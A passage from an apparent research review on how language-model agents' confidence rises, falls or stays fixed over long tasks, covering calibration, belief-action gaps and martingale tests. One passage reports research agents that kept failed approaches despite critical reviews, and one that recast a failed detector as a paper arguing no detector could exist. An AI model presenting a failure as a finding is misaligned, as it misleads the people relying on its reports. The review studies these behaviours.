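The fall in average confidence from 77% at the halfway point to 65% at the end comes from these search runs, and it is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. In runs that ended with the right answer, final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, it was 6 points lower. About 31% of the runs succeeded, so the overall change should be about

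0.31 × 15 − 0.69 × 6 = +0.5 points,

which is almost no change, and certainly not a fall of 12 points.

One of the two comparisons starts from confidence at the halfway mark, and the other from average confidence over the first 70% of the run. Both could be correct if confidence peaked near the middle, about 12 points above that average. The comparisons might also cover different sets of runs. The appendix charts confidence only over the last ten steps, so it doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

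The split between successful and failed runs is the firmer result, because it appeared in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Changes in the search agents' confidence also tracked success better than those in either coding experiment. Their confidence rose when they had the right answer and fell slightly when they did not, though only at the very end of a run. Barkan's Sonnet agents became more confident even on tasks they would fail, and Kaddour's assessors lost confidence even in runs that would succeed.

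### Why command-line tasks look different

*Last Step Matters* also tested three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. GLM-4.7's confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72 on these tasks, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 on the search questions. For two Qwen models, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78. The agents switched paths much less often than on BrowseComp.

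The researchers think the difference arises because commands can have lasting effects, whereas searches change nothing. An agent that is searching can drop one line of inquiry and start another, losing only the steps it has used. But a command can delete a file or alter a program, and the agent has to deal with the result in every later step. An early mistake is therefore more likely to decide the outcome when an agent runs commands, so early doubt should predict failure better.

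This is plausible, but the switching figures don't fully fit it. Agents switched less on Humanity's Last Exam than on the command line, yet their midway confidence was weak on both. That comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers measured midway confidence only in runs of at least 11 steps, and longer runs may contain more switches than average. The software that counts switches was also checked only against search runs, and a coding agent could change course by editing another file without announcing a different approach.

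Task difficulty is a rival explanation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that uses only a software task's problem statement and reaches an AUROC of 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's confidence on Terminal-Bench might likewise mainly reflect which of the 89 tasks are hard. A within-task AUROC would show whether it does.

Lasting changes also aren't enough by themselves to make an agent's confidence predict its success. Actions in Hathidara's simulated household had lasting effects too, but the agent's confidence before training predicted success barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.517. The agent was a small, older model, so this result limits the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

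### Giving up right answers

If agents change course too readily, the main harm is likely to be that they abandon good ideas. Researchers first described this problem in models that reason at length before they answer. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that such models often dropped promising lines of reasoning early, and switched more often in wrong answers than in right ones. One solution by QwQ-32B-Preview contained 25 separate lines of thought. *SteadyThought* (2026) describes the same problem as a choice between completing a promising thought and switching, often wastefully, to a new one.

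The models switched more on harder problems, where anyone would try more approaches and fail more often. The link between switching and wrong answers therefore does not prove that switching causes them.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has more direct evidence. It first tested six models on BrowseComp questions from memory, with four attempts per question. On average, the models answered 26.1% of the questions correctly at least once. It then gave them a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answers, and the average fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5's score fell the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models often failed to give right answers they could produce from memory when their searches couldn't confirm them.

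This is the strongest evidence that agents can be too willing to give up an idea. Failing to find support in a collection that contains none is a weak reason to drop an answer, particularly when the agent could have kept it as its best guess. Some of the remaining documents looked relevant but led to other answers, so the agents also met misleading evidence. Not every lost answer was a change of mind, because a search agent can also use up its budget without giving any answer, as Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) found in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*

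### New searches for an old belief

An agent can change its search many times without giving up a false belief. Even in the Bartels example, the agent had no false belief to give up. It had no candidate during its first four steps, and its two switches changed which clues it searched for first. It favoured no one until it found Bartels, and after that it only checked him.

Liu, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, measured switching from agents' search queries rather than from what agents write about their plans. They called a change from one query to the next a pivot when the word overlap was below 25%. Across six agents, 44% to 70% of changes were pivots. When they compared agents on the same question, pivoting was unrelated to getting the answer right.

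In one of their cases, GLM 5.1 held on to a mistaken belief and gave a wrong answer after 38 searches. The clues pointed to Idaho, and the correct answer was the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about bordering a region of a neighbouring country and decided that the place could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, found a way to make every other clue fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird. It was the most accurate of the six agents, and nearly half of its query changes across all questions were pivots. Kimi K2.6 solved the same question in 37 searches by listing possible states and testing each one against the clues.

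An agent can pivot often and still fail. On another question, Kimi made 54 pivots in 90 searches, guessing at one video game and life skill after another, and ran out of budget without identifying the author it needed. GLM solved that question by fixing on one person in the chain and checking the connections. Over all 830 questions, GLM was right and Kimi wrong on 109, while Kimi was right and GLM wrong on 68. Whether committing early helps depends on whether the first idea is right, and the number of pivots doesn't measure that.

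Other work on search agents is consistent with this. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of questions about Korea, describes "candidate capture", in which an agent picks a plausible answer before checking all the clues and then searches only for material about that answer. In *LiveBrowseComp*, more than half of queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved, and the share rose above 60% later in the run. After a failed search, the agents often reworded the same query. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents tend to alternate between changing a query substantially and resubmitting an earlier one, so some apparent changes of direction return to earlier searches.

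An agent's expressions of doubt do not reliably show that its beliefs have changed either. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) measured confidence in models that handle images and text, just before and just after they expressed hesitation in their reasoning, and found that it did not consistently fall. In one example, a model hesitated six times, reached a wrong answer and still rated its confidence at 9 out of 10. Searching an agent's text for phrases like "let me try a different approach" can therefore show what it announced, but not whether its view of the answer changed.

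The same difference appears in longer projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents reran experiments and added checks when their own reviews criticised the work. The reviews were consistently negative, yet neither agent abandoned its approach and started again. One tried to build a detector, failed several times, then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. The requirement to produce a paper may have encouraged this, but both agents could have started again by handing the problem to a new copy with no record of the failed attempts. They often used such copies for other work but rarely to restart.

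## The view that agents fail to act on what they know

Researchers who hold the third view find agents that choose badly even though they have the information they need, sometimes in their own written reasoning. These researchers therefore doubt that confidence is what keeps an agent on a failing plan, which people who debate whether confidence rises or falls tend to assume.

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and the state of the supplier, drove the costs. Each week, each model received noisy signs of these conditions, placed an order and had to write down its reasons. A separate model then checked which problems those reasons mentioned.

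In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a congested port in week 16 and skipped its order by sea. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks. It ordered nothing, reasoning that more units would be too many with 104 in transit, even though those 104 were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed.

To find out how much a diagnosis was worth, Deb and Krishnan compared each model's costs with those of two simple programs. One ignores the symptoms and tops up to a fixed stock level. The other uses the same symptoms the model is given to calculate the probability of each hidden condition, then picks the cheapest order from a short list.

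skill = (cost of ignoring symptoms − model's cost) / (cost of ignoring symptoms − cost of using them well)

A score of 0 means the model did no better than the program that ignores the symptoms, and 1 means it matched the program that uses them.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay | Skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks that still ended out of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 26% |
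| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models identified most of the problems, usually within a week, yet two spent more than a program that didn't detect any. Some of the waste came from doing too much. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek fixed its freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra stock and ordered 80 more units. It was selling about 20 units a week and already had 117 on the way.

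The last column overstates the failure to act. Every model ran out of stock more often in the bad weeks it diagnosed than in the bad weeks it missed, because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. The better program knew the exact odds that congestion would last another week, while the models had only a description in words. They may have placed some bad orders because they didn't know how long the trouble would last, even when they had identified it.

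In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a similar gap in games with hidden information. Some were repeated games in which the model had to infer an opponent's habits from a growing record of past rounds. In four of five comparisons, a probe on the model's activations recovered the hidden fact more accurately than the model did when asked. Acting on what the probe recovered would have raised the model's payoff in about 95% of games. The decoded beliefs also became less consistent with the rules of probability as play went on. However, in the repeated games the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and a preference for certain letters explained some of their bad moves.

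Reasoning can close much of the gap between knowing and acting. In one test in *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), every task required an external tool. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B often judged correctly that it needed the tool and then didn't call it. This was more common than calling the tool after judging it unnecessary, by 42.6 percentage points. In the version of the model that reasons first, the difference was only 2.0 points.

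### Splitting a bad decision into two parts

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied what effect reasoning has. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, a text map of a 9 × 9 grid. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, moving one cell at a time. Across 200 runs and 3,194 decisions, they compared the move it made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to answer immediately.

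The researchers needed to estimate the model's beliefs and goals. To estimate its beliefs, they trained probes to read its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The probes gave a probability q(s) for every possible state s of the game. To estimate its goals, they used inverse reinforcement learning, looking for the value g(s) of each state that would best explain the model's moves.

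If move a in state s leads to state T(s, a), the regret of that move is the value it gives up compared with the best move available:

ρ(s, a) = max over a′ of g(T(s, a′)) − g(T(s, a))

Averaging this over the states the model might believe it is in gives the expected regret, Δ = E[ρ(s, a)]. It splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I:

R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

I = E[max over a′ of g(T(s, a′))] − max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))]

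R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not choosing the best move given its beliefs. I is the value of knowing the state, or how much better the agent could do if it had no doubt about the state.

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that it holds the key. Walking to the door is worth 1 if it has the key and 0 if it doesn't, while going back for the key is worth 0 if it has the key and 1 if it doesn't. The agent goes back. Its expected regret is 0.8, because there was an 80% chance that it already had the key and should have gone to the door. Going to the door had an expected value of 0.8 and going back only 0.2, so R is the difference, 0.6. If the agent had known for certain whether it had the key, it could have guaranteed a value of 1, which is 0.2 more than the expected value of going to the door, so I is 0.2.

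| Average over all decisions | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves matched its decoded beliefs more closely, even though those beliefs had become more diffuse. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not help simply by making the model's beliefs about its location more precise.

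The fall in R overstates the improvement, because a vaguer belief can lower R by itself. If the agent in the example were only 50% sure that it held the key, both moves would have the same expected value. The same move, going back, would then give R = 0 and I = 0.5. In the experiment, about half of the fall in R was offset by a rise in I. The other half was a real drop in regret if the inferred values were right, but those values were rough. On new states, they predicted 29% of the model's immediate moves and 45% of its moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

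The most direct examples don't depend on the inferred values. Okcu and colleagues examined three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When they asked it separately, it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked. These are only three cases, though, and a separate question may bring out information the model didn't use when it chose.

### When a choice settles

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced the model to pick a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and the median decision settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the text announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled already, typically 523 tokens earlier. Few of the changes came from correcting a fact, since only 14 of 682 coincided with a change in whether the model's reports about its surroundings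 were right.

Here, a choice is "settled" after the last change in the preferred move, which can only be identified in hindsight. The choice was still easy to change. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it every time if its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. Higher confidence did make the model less likely to switch, which is a reason not to dismiss confidence altogether. But the inserted sentence gave no evidence for its claim, so switching was not necessarily a good response.

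In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked a 4-billion-parameter model's preference between "yes" and "no" as it wrote its reasoning, measured as the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. In their main tests, the preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, and it matched the model's eventual answer even when that answer was false. Altering the model's activations shifted the preference but did not reliably change the answer.

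The grid experiment can't show whether the gap widens over a long run. At each step the model saw the current map and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves or reasoning, so the results describe how a single decision forms.

### Settled runs can be right or wrong

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for commitment in agents that do accumulate a history. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 HotpotQA questions, ten times each, by searching for and reading documents. They compared the model's activations at step 4 across runs of the same question, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. They also measured how much the runs differed in length, as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean.

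Questions with more similar activations at step 4 had more consistent run lengths, with a correlation of −0.35. That accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. The link was fairly strong on easy questions (−0.57) and absent on hard ones (−0.02).

Much of the link between similar activations and consistent run lengths came from what the agents had read. Similarity between the retrieved texts predicted consistent run lengths (correlation −0.63) better than similarity between activations did. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text, the activations had no detectable link with run length. Agents that read the same pages tend to have similar internal states and behave alike, and this can happen without any unwillingness to reconsider.

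The activations also looked much the same whether the agent had settled on a right or a wrong answer. Average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions that the agent nearly always answered correctly, and 0.932 on 21 questions that it nearly always got wrong while mostly repeating one answer. That difference is small enough to be chance. A monitor using three partial runs could predict fairly well which questions would produce erratic runs (AUROC 0.81), but steady runs would still need an independent check for correctness.

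In another test, Mehta and Datta told the agent after step 3 to commit to a reasoning strategy. Run lengths varied 28% less than when they added neutral text of the same length, but accuracy was about the same, at 90.8% and 90.2%. Without any added text, it was 92.3%. No agent was observed refusing a correction in these experiments, so they show that runs settle early, but not that they settle *too* early.

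### Whether stated confidence guides choices

The job experiment by Barkan and colleagues suggests that agents' decisions are related to their stated confidence, which might not be the case if they often acted against what they know. For each level of profit a model had reached, the researchers looked for the estimate of success that best separated the jobs it accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs correctly sorted nearly all of each model's decisions.

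At the cut-off, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. This let Barkan and colleagues work out how much each model valued money:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the profit so far, p is the cut-off and u is the value the model places on a given profit. If a model with no profit accepts only jobs it is at least 75% sure of, and gaining a dollar is worth 1, then losing a dollar must be worth −3. Every model was cautious in this way. A cut-off also explains Sonnet 3.5's growing caution, since a small drop in its estimates can push many jobs below the cut-off.

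However, the models gave their estimate and then their decision in one short reply, which made it easy to keep the two consistent. Barkan and colleagues also fitted the cut-offs after the fact, and a low cut-off will fit a model that accepts almost every job, whatever its estimates are.

When a model is asked for its belief in one conversation and for a decision in another, the two answers often disagree. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, measured seven models' beliefs about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, then offered them bets at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market gives it 50% should bet that it will happen. Each model bet on the side its own belief favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models mostly bet on the other side. Poor arithmetic can't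 explain this in the stronger models, which bet perfectly on a coin toss. The bets weren't random either, because each model made similar bets under two different payoff rules.

One possible explanation is that, by the time the models bet, their beliefs had changed from the ones Pal and colleagues had measured. The betting prompt included the market's odds and an instruction to form an estimate, and the models could reason before they bet.

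Their second test is closer to the question of revising a plan. They told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that firmness always rises with confidence, GPT-4o scored 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.04. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored −0.89, which means it tended to give way more often when it was more confident. Most models scored higher when they were required to state their confidence. Together with Barkan's result, this suggests that a number influences a model's choices more when the model has written it down and can read it.

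Consistency also depends on how capable the model is. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings, such as deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Each case came with 16 differently worded questions and decisions. For the best models, one stated probability predicted each of the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. It did much worse for weak models. The models in Pal's study date from 2024 and 2025, so their inconsistency may partly reflect their age.

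Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times. The particular reasoning a model wrote explained about half of the variation in its stated probability. So if a supervisor asks a copy of the model without the run's history, the answer may not reflect beliefs that the agent formed during the run.

All of these were single decisions or short exchanges, and the evidence over longer sequences is mixed. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose successive batches of experiments. The beliefs in their reasoning agreed well with the beliefs implied by their choices, and they tended to overreact to new results rather than keeping their first ideas. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that a model's stated belief and its move could disagree in a chess variant with hidden information.

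### What lowering an agent's confidence would change

Suppose a developer trains an agent to report 60% confidence where it used to report 90%. If the training changes only what it reports to a supervisor, its behaviour may not change. If the lower confidence also affects its choices, Barkan's results suggest that the agent will turn down more work and perhaps stop sooner. That would help when the agent should hand a task back, but it wouldn't help the agent find a better plan.

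Whether an agent should change plans depends on how the plans compare. Suppose an agent gives its current plan a 40% chance of success and an alternative 60%, and switching takes enough effort to offset 15 percentage points of success. The alternative is then worth 45 points against 40, so the agent should switch. If training halves both estimates, the alternative is worth 30 − 15 = 15 points and the current plan 20, so the agent should stay. A general loss of confidence has made it less willing to change course. To become more flexible in the right way, it would have to lower its estimate only for the plan that the evidence counts against.

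Even that would not have corrected the stock orders. Claude was right about the port but counted trapped units as available stock, and DeepSeek was right about the canal but overspent in response. More doubt would have made either diagnosis less accurate. A developer who lowers an agent's confidence therefore needs to check what the agent does afterwards, including whether it abandons plans that were working.

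## How much confidence should change, and why the studies disagree

An agent should become more confident when its tests start to pass and less confident when one patch after another fails, so a change in confidence is not a fault in itself. To classify a change as drift, a researcher has to know how confidence would have changed over the same runs if the agent had handled its evidence correctly. Probability theory can't give the correct confidence for a single run, but it limits how the confidence of an agent that handles evidence correctly can change on average.

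### What a calibrated average does

Take a fixed set of runs, and let cₜ be the probability of success that the agent states at step t, given the history hₜ. If the agent is calibrated, the runs at each level of confidence succeed at that rate, so the average over all the runs equals the success rate at every step:

E[cₜ] = P(success)

If 35% of the runs succeed, the average confidence estimate across all runs should be 35% at both step 1 and step 40, even if the estimates for individual runs have moved far apart.

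An agent that makes full use of its history also can't expect its next estimate to be higher or lower than its present one:

E[cₜ₊₁ | hₜ] = cₜ

If an agent at 60% expects the next test result to bring it to 70% on average, it already has reason to say 70%. Its confidence now should equal the average confidence it expects to have after the result. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Such a sequence can have many small rises as long as a few large falls balance them. For example, an agent at 90% might have a 90% chance of moving up to 95% and a 10% chance of dropping to 45%, which averages out at 90%. Its confidence would then rise in about nine runs out of ten, even though the average change is zero.

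Both rules apply only while the question stays the same, as with "Will this run succeed?", which refers to one event throughout. "Is my current plan right?" refers to a new event whenever the plan changes, so average confidence in it can rise or fall. Confidence in whichever answer the agent currently favours should normally rise. An agent that starts undecided between two answers and ends 80% sure of one has gone from 50% to 80%, whichever answer the evidence supported. Moore's human forecasters could therefore become much more confident over time and stay close to calibrated.

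### How far an estimate should move

Probability theory also limits how much estimates should jump about. The economists Augenblick and Rabin proved the main result in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). Measure uncertainty as c(1 − c), which is 0.25 at a confidence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster whose estimates form a martingale, the expected squared change equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

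E[(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ)²] = E[cₜ(1 − cₜ)] − E[cₜ₊₁(1 − cₜ₊₁)]

The proof uses the fact that the next estimate equals cₜ on average, which simplifies the left side to E[cₜ₊₁²] − E[cₜ²]. The two estimates also have the same average, so this difference equals the right side. The result holds for any kind of evidence, and summing over the steps of a run extends it to the whole run.

Suppose an agent is 50% confident and runs a test that is equally likely to move its confidence to 80% or 20%. The squared change is 0.3² = 0.09 either way. Uncertainty falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, also a drop of 0.09.

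An agent whose confidence goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, to 80% and back to 50% has a total squared movement of 0.36 but is as uncertain as when it started. This can happen by chance in one run. If movement also exceeds the drop in uncertainty on average over many runs, the agent is overreacting to weak evidence. An agent that climbs from 50% to 90% in forty one-point steps has a total squared movement of only 0.004, while its uncertainty has fallen by 0.16. If most of its runs look like this, it has the opposite fault: its later rises were predictable from its earlier ones, and it should have made them sooner or not at all.

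The same measure of uncertainty shows what should happen on runs that fail. Among runs at confidence c, a share of 1 − c will fail, so average confidence on failing runs is

E[cₜ | failure] = E[cₜ(1 − cₜ)] / P(failure)

Squared changes can't be negative, so the top of this fraction can't grow. In the example above, where half the runs fail, average confidence on failing runs falls from 50% (0.25 / 0.5) before the test to 32% (0.16 / 0.5) after it. A calibrated agent that learns anything becomes less confident, on average, on the runs it will fail.

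### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the agent in the date example starts out 50% confident that the formatter is at fault. It reads a bug report, a support ticket and a chat message, each of which links the wrong dates to a recent change in the formatter. Each is twice as likely to turn up if the formatter is at fault as if it isn't. If the three are independent, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. But if the ticket quotes the report and the message quotes the ticket, the agent has one piece of evidence, and the odds should be only 2 to 1, or 67%.

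The agent then finds a page that shows the same wrong date without using the formatter. Finding such a page is four times as likely if the fault is outside the formatter as it is if the fault is in the formatter.

| | After three texts | After the contrary page |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that counts three sources | 89% | 67% |
| Agent that counts one source | 67% | 33% |

If each agent keeps its plan as long as the plan is more likely right than wrong, only the second agent changes course, even though both divided their odds by four after reading the contrary page. The first agent responded correctly to the new evidence, although it looks stubborn. Its mistake came earlier, so an experimenter who looked only at how it handled the contrary page would miss it.

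Agents have many chances to make this mistake, since a long history repeats the same diagnosis in plans, summaries and code comments. Average confidence may not reveal it. If the single source is equally likely to point toward or away from the formatter, an agent that double-counts ends at 89% or 11% equally often, so its average stays at 50%. The sign of double-counting is that beliefs move further in the direction they already lean. The first text moves the agent to 67% or 33%, and the repeats then push it to 89% or 11%.

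In *First Impressions Matter* (1999), the economists Rabin and Schrag modelled a different error. A person receives a series of independent signals about which of two hypotheses is true, and each signal is right with probability θ. Once the person leans towards one hypothesis, they misread each signal against it as a signal for it with probability q. They don't know they misread signals, and they update correctly on the signals they think they saw.

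If each signal favours the truth with probability θ, and a person misreads a fraction q of the signals that contradict their current view as supporting it, then a person who leans the wrong way will see support for the error with probability (1 − θ) + qθ. This is more than half when q > 1 − 1/(2θ). When signals favour the truth two to one, θ is 2/3 and the threshold for q is 1/4. At that θ, a person who misreads half of the contrary signals has a 5 in 21 chance, about 24%, of becoming permanently convinced of the wrong hypothesis, even with unlimited evidence.

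Double-counting evidence and misreading contrary evidence need different remedies. Someone who double-counts will always change their mind given enough independent contrary evidence, but someone who misreads that evidence may take more of it as further confirmation.

### Which published trends break the rules

The Claude Sonnet models tested by Barkan and colleagues grew more confident on average over a fixed set of tasks, and also on the tasks they went on to fail. Both increases break the rules for how confidence should change. The models' average confidence was above their success rate from the start, so the rise can't have been a correction of initial underconfidence.

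The falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured is also inconsistent with calibration. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 35% of its runs, so a calibrated assessor would have averaged about 35% before the run and at every checkpoint. The actual averages fell from 70% to 47%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the assessors averaged 17% late in the run and 61% when they saw only the finished patch. They had different material in the two cases, but calibrated assessors would have averaged about 27%, Claude's success rate, in both. Better material helps an assessor tell successful runs from failed ones, but it should not change that average.

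An agent's confidence can fall towards its success rate even if it reads all the evidence correctly. An agent that wrongly believes it can solve 70% of such tasks will become less confident as it meets evidence to the contrary. But the same evidence should also help it tell runs that will succeed from runs that will fail, and GPT and Claude did not get better at this.

The size of the fall points the same way. For a calibrated forecaster with success rate μ, the gap between average confidence on successes and on failures is

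E[cₜ | success] − E[cₜ | failure] = Var(cₜ) / (μ(1 − μ))

The two averages stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. With Claude's success rate of 27%, a calibrated assessor with a gap that small would give estimates with a variance of at most 0.05 × 0.197, or a standard deviation of about 10 points. Most of its estimates would fall between about 17% and 37%. Claude's average fell by 41 points between the first checkpoint and the last, and most of that movement was unrelated to which runs would succeed.

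Search agents come closer to following the rules. In *Last Step Matters*, confidence rose in successful runs and fell by less in failed ones, but failed runs were more common, so the changes largely cancelled out. The agents were still far too confident at the end. The rules also don't strictly apply, because most of the estimates were about the current step.

An agent can pass all these tests without being a useful forecaster. If 35% of the runs in a set succeed, an agent that answered 35% for every run would pass.

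### How averaging can create a trend

Researchers average over runs in different ways, and the choice can produce a trend where there is no drift. Imagine a search agent with a budget of ten searches. Half of its questions have an answer that it can find, and the answer is equally likely to turn up at any of the ten searches. The agent knows all this, recognises the answer when it sees it and stops at once. After t failed searches, its correct confidence is

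(0.5 − 0.05t) / (1 − 0.05t)

The agent is perfectly calibrated, and these are its average confidence levels under three methods:

| Method | Start | Halfway | Before the last search | After the last search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By search number, counting finished runs at their final value | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| By search number, counting only unfinished runs | 50% | 33% | 9% | 9% |
| By share of each run completed | 50% | 38% | 21% | 50% |

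In the first two rows, "halfway" means after five searches and "the last search" means the tenth. The final figure in the second row covers only the runs that reached the tenth search. In the third row, both points depend on each run's own length.

Only the first method, which Barkan and colleagues used, gives the flat line of average confidence that the rules predict. The second gives a falling line because successful runs leave the set. The agent is still calibrated at each step, since only 33% of the runs that reach the sixth search succeed.

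The third method lines up runs by their end points, which nobody knows while a run is going on. Kaddour's checkpoints and the progress scale in *Last Step Matters* both do this. The agent stops when it finds the answer, so it hasn't found it at any earlier point, and the average therefore dips and then jumps at the end. The search agents tend to stop when they think they have the answer, which may explain some of the late jump in how well their confidence predicted success. *Last Step Matters* also left out runs of fewer than 11 steps, which again depends on knowing how long each run lasted.

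This effect could explain part of the drop in Claude's confidence below its success rate in Kaddour's experiment. It can't explain the whole drop, because the estimates made before the run were already 37 points too high, and at that stage there is no run length to adjust for. It also can't explain the rise in confidence that Barkan found.

### Other reasons for the disagreement

Barkan's agents judged their own unfinished work and could probably still see their earlier estimates. Their prompt said that 70 tool calls were more than the task strictly needed, so they had reason to expect time to fix mistakes. Kaddour's assessors saw each run for the first time and were instructed to look for confusion. If agents treat their own text as evidence, as the theory of delusion predicts, a separate assessor that made none of the choices should be less affected. Neither experiment tested both kinds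 of judge, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

The models and tasks differed as well. Confidence rose most clearly for Claude Sonnet models in Barkan's study and fell most steeply for Claude Opus 4.5 in Kaddour's, so it moved in opposite directions for models from the same developer. Kaddour's tasks were also harder, and harder tasks usually leave more failed commands for an assessor to read.

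Training may have changed how readily models express doubt. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared 15,282 reasoning texts from 15 models. Training models to reason at length made them test hypotheses, correct themselves and acknowledge uncertainty more often. But acknowledging uncertainty often did not predict whether the answer was right, and was sometimes associated with wrong answers. A model trained this way could express more doubt over a long run without that doubt becoming more informative, the pattern Kaddour and colleagues found.

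Irrelevant text could also lower confidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models became less confident when given evidence unrelated to the question, although such evidence should not change a belief. Search agents read many irrelevant pages. A failed search justifies some doubt, because the answer is then less likely to be easy to find, but an agent that also lost confidence with every irrelevant page would end up doubting too much.

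Studies that measure confidence from token probabilities, not from what the model states, also have to account for length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports that such measures largely detect the length of reasoning texts, since shorter texts are more often correct.

### Testing models for predictable changes

Several researchers have tested language models against the martingale property directly. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked at whether a model's present belief predicts the change that follows. They fitted a line

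Δb = M × b + constant

where b is the belief before a step of reasoning and Δb is the change. M should be zero. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, as they do for the double-counter. With M at 0.10, a belief that starts 50 points above another gains 5 more points on it at the next step.

Six models answered three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference had accepted a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each stage. When a model reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and topic. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall. When two copies of a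 model debated forecasts, 12 of the 18 values of M were negative and none differed clearly from zero.

He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment, but overly cautious early estimates could also produce it. If a model starts at 60% when its information justifies 80%, and then rises to 80%, M is positive even though the final belief is better. Their accuracy results are partial evidence against this explanation. On forecasts, combinations with M further from zero had worse Brier scores, and when M was about 0.04 the models did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. They did not find the same link for paper decisions.

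The models in that experiment received no new information as they reasoned. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* tested models that did, and found the opposite. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models chose batches of experiments over ten rounds and saw the measured results after each round. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave each option, such as a particular solvent, of being in the best combination. Beliefs moved too much on every dataset analysed, and M was negative. The first results moved beliefs about three times as far as later ones. The models also overreacted when the researchers disguised the chemistry as a choice among cars, animals and trees, so their knowledge of chemistry wasn't the cause.

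The same researchers found that noisy measurement can make a rational agent look as if it overreacts. Suppose an agent's belief stays at 60% but the readings come out at 50% or 70% by chance. A reading of 70% will tend to come before a lower one and a reading of 50% before a higher one, as if the agent kept reversing itself. For a rational agent whose beliefs have variance V, independent noise with variance σ² gives

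M = −σ² / (V + σ²)

Noise in the readings also adds 2σ² of false movement to each step. To correct M, the researchers use the reading from one step earlier, which has different noise. In a simulated rational agent, this correction moved M from −0.035 to 0.002. The overreaction in the chemistry experiments remained after the correction. He et al. didn't correct for this noise, but it would have lowered their scores, so it can't explain why they were positive.

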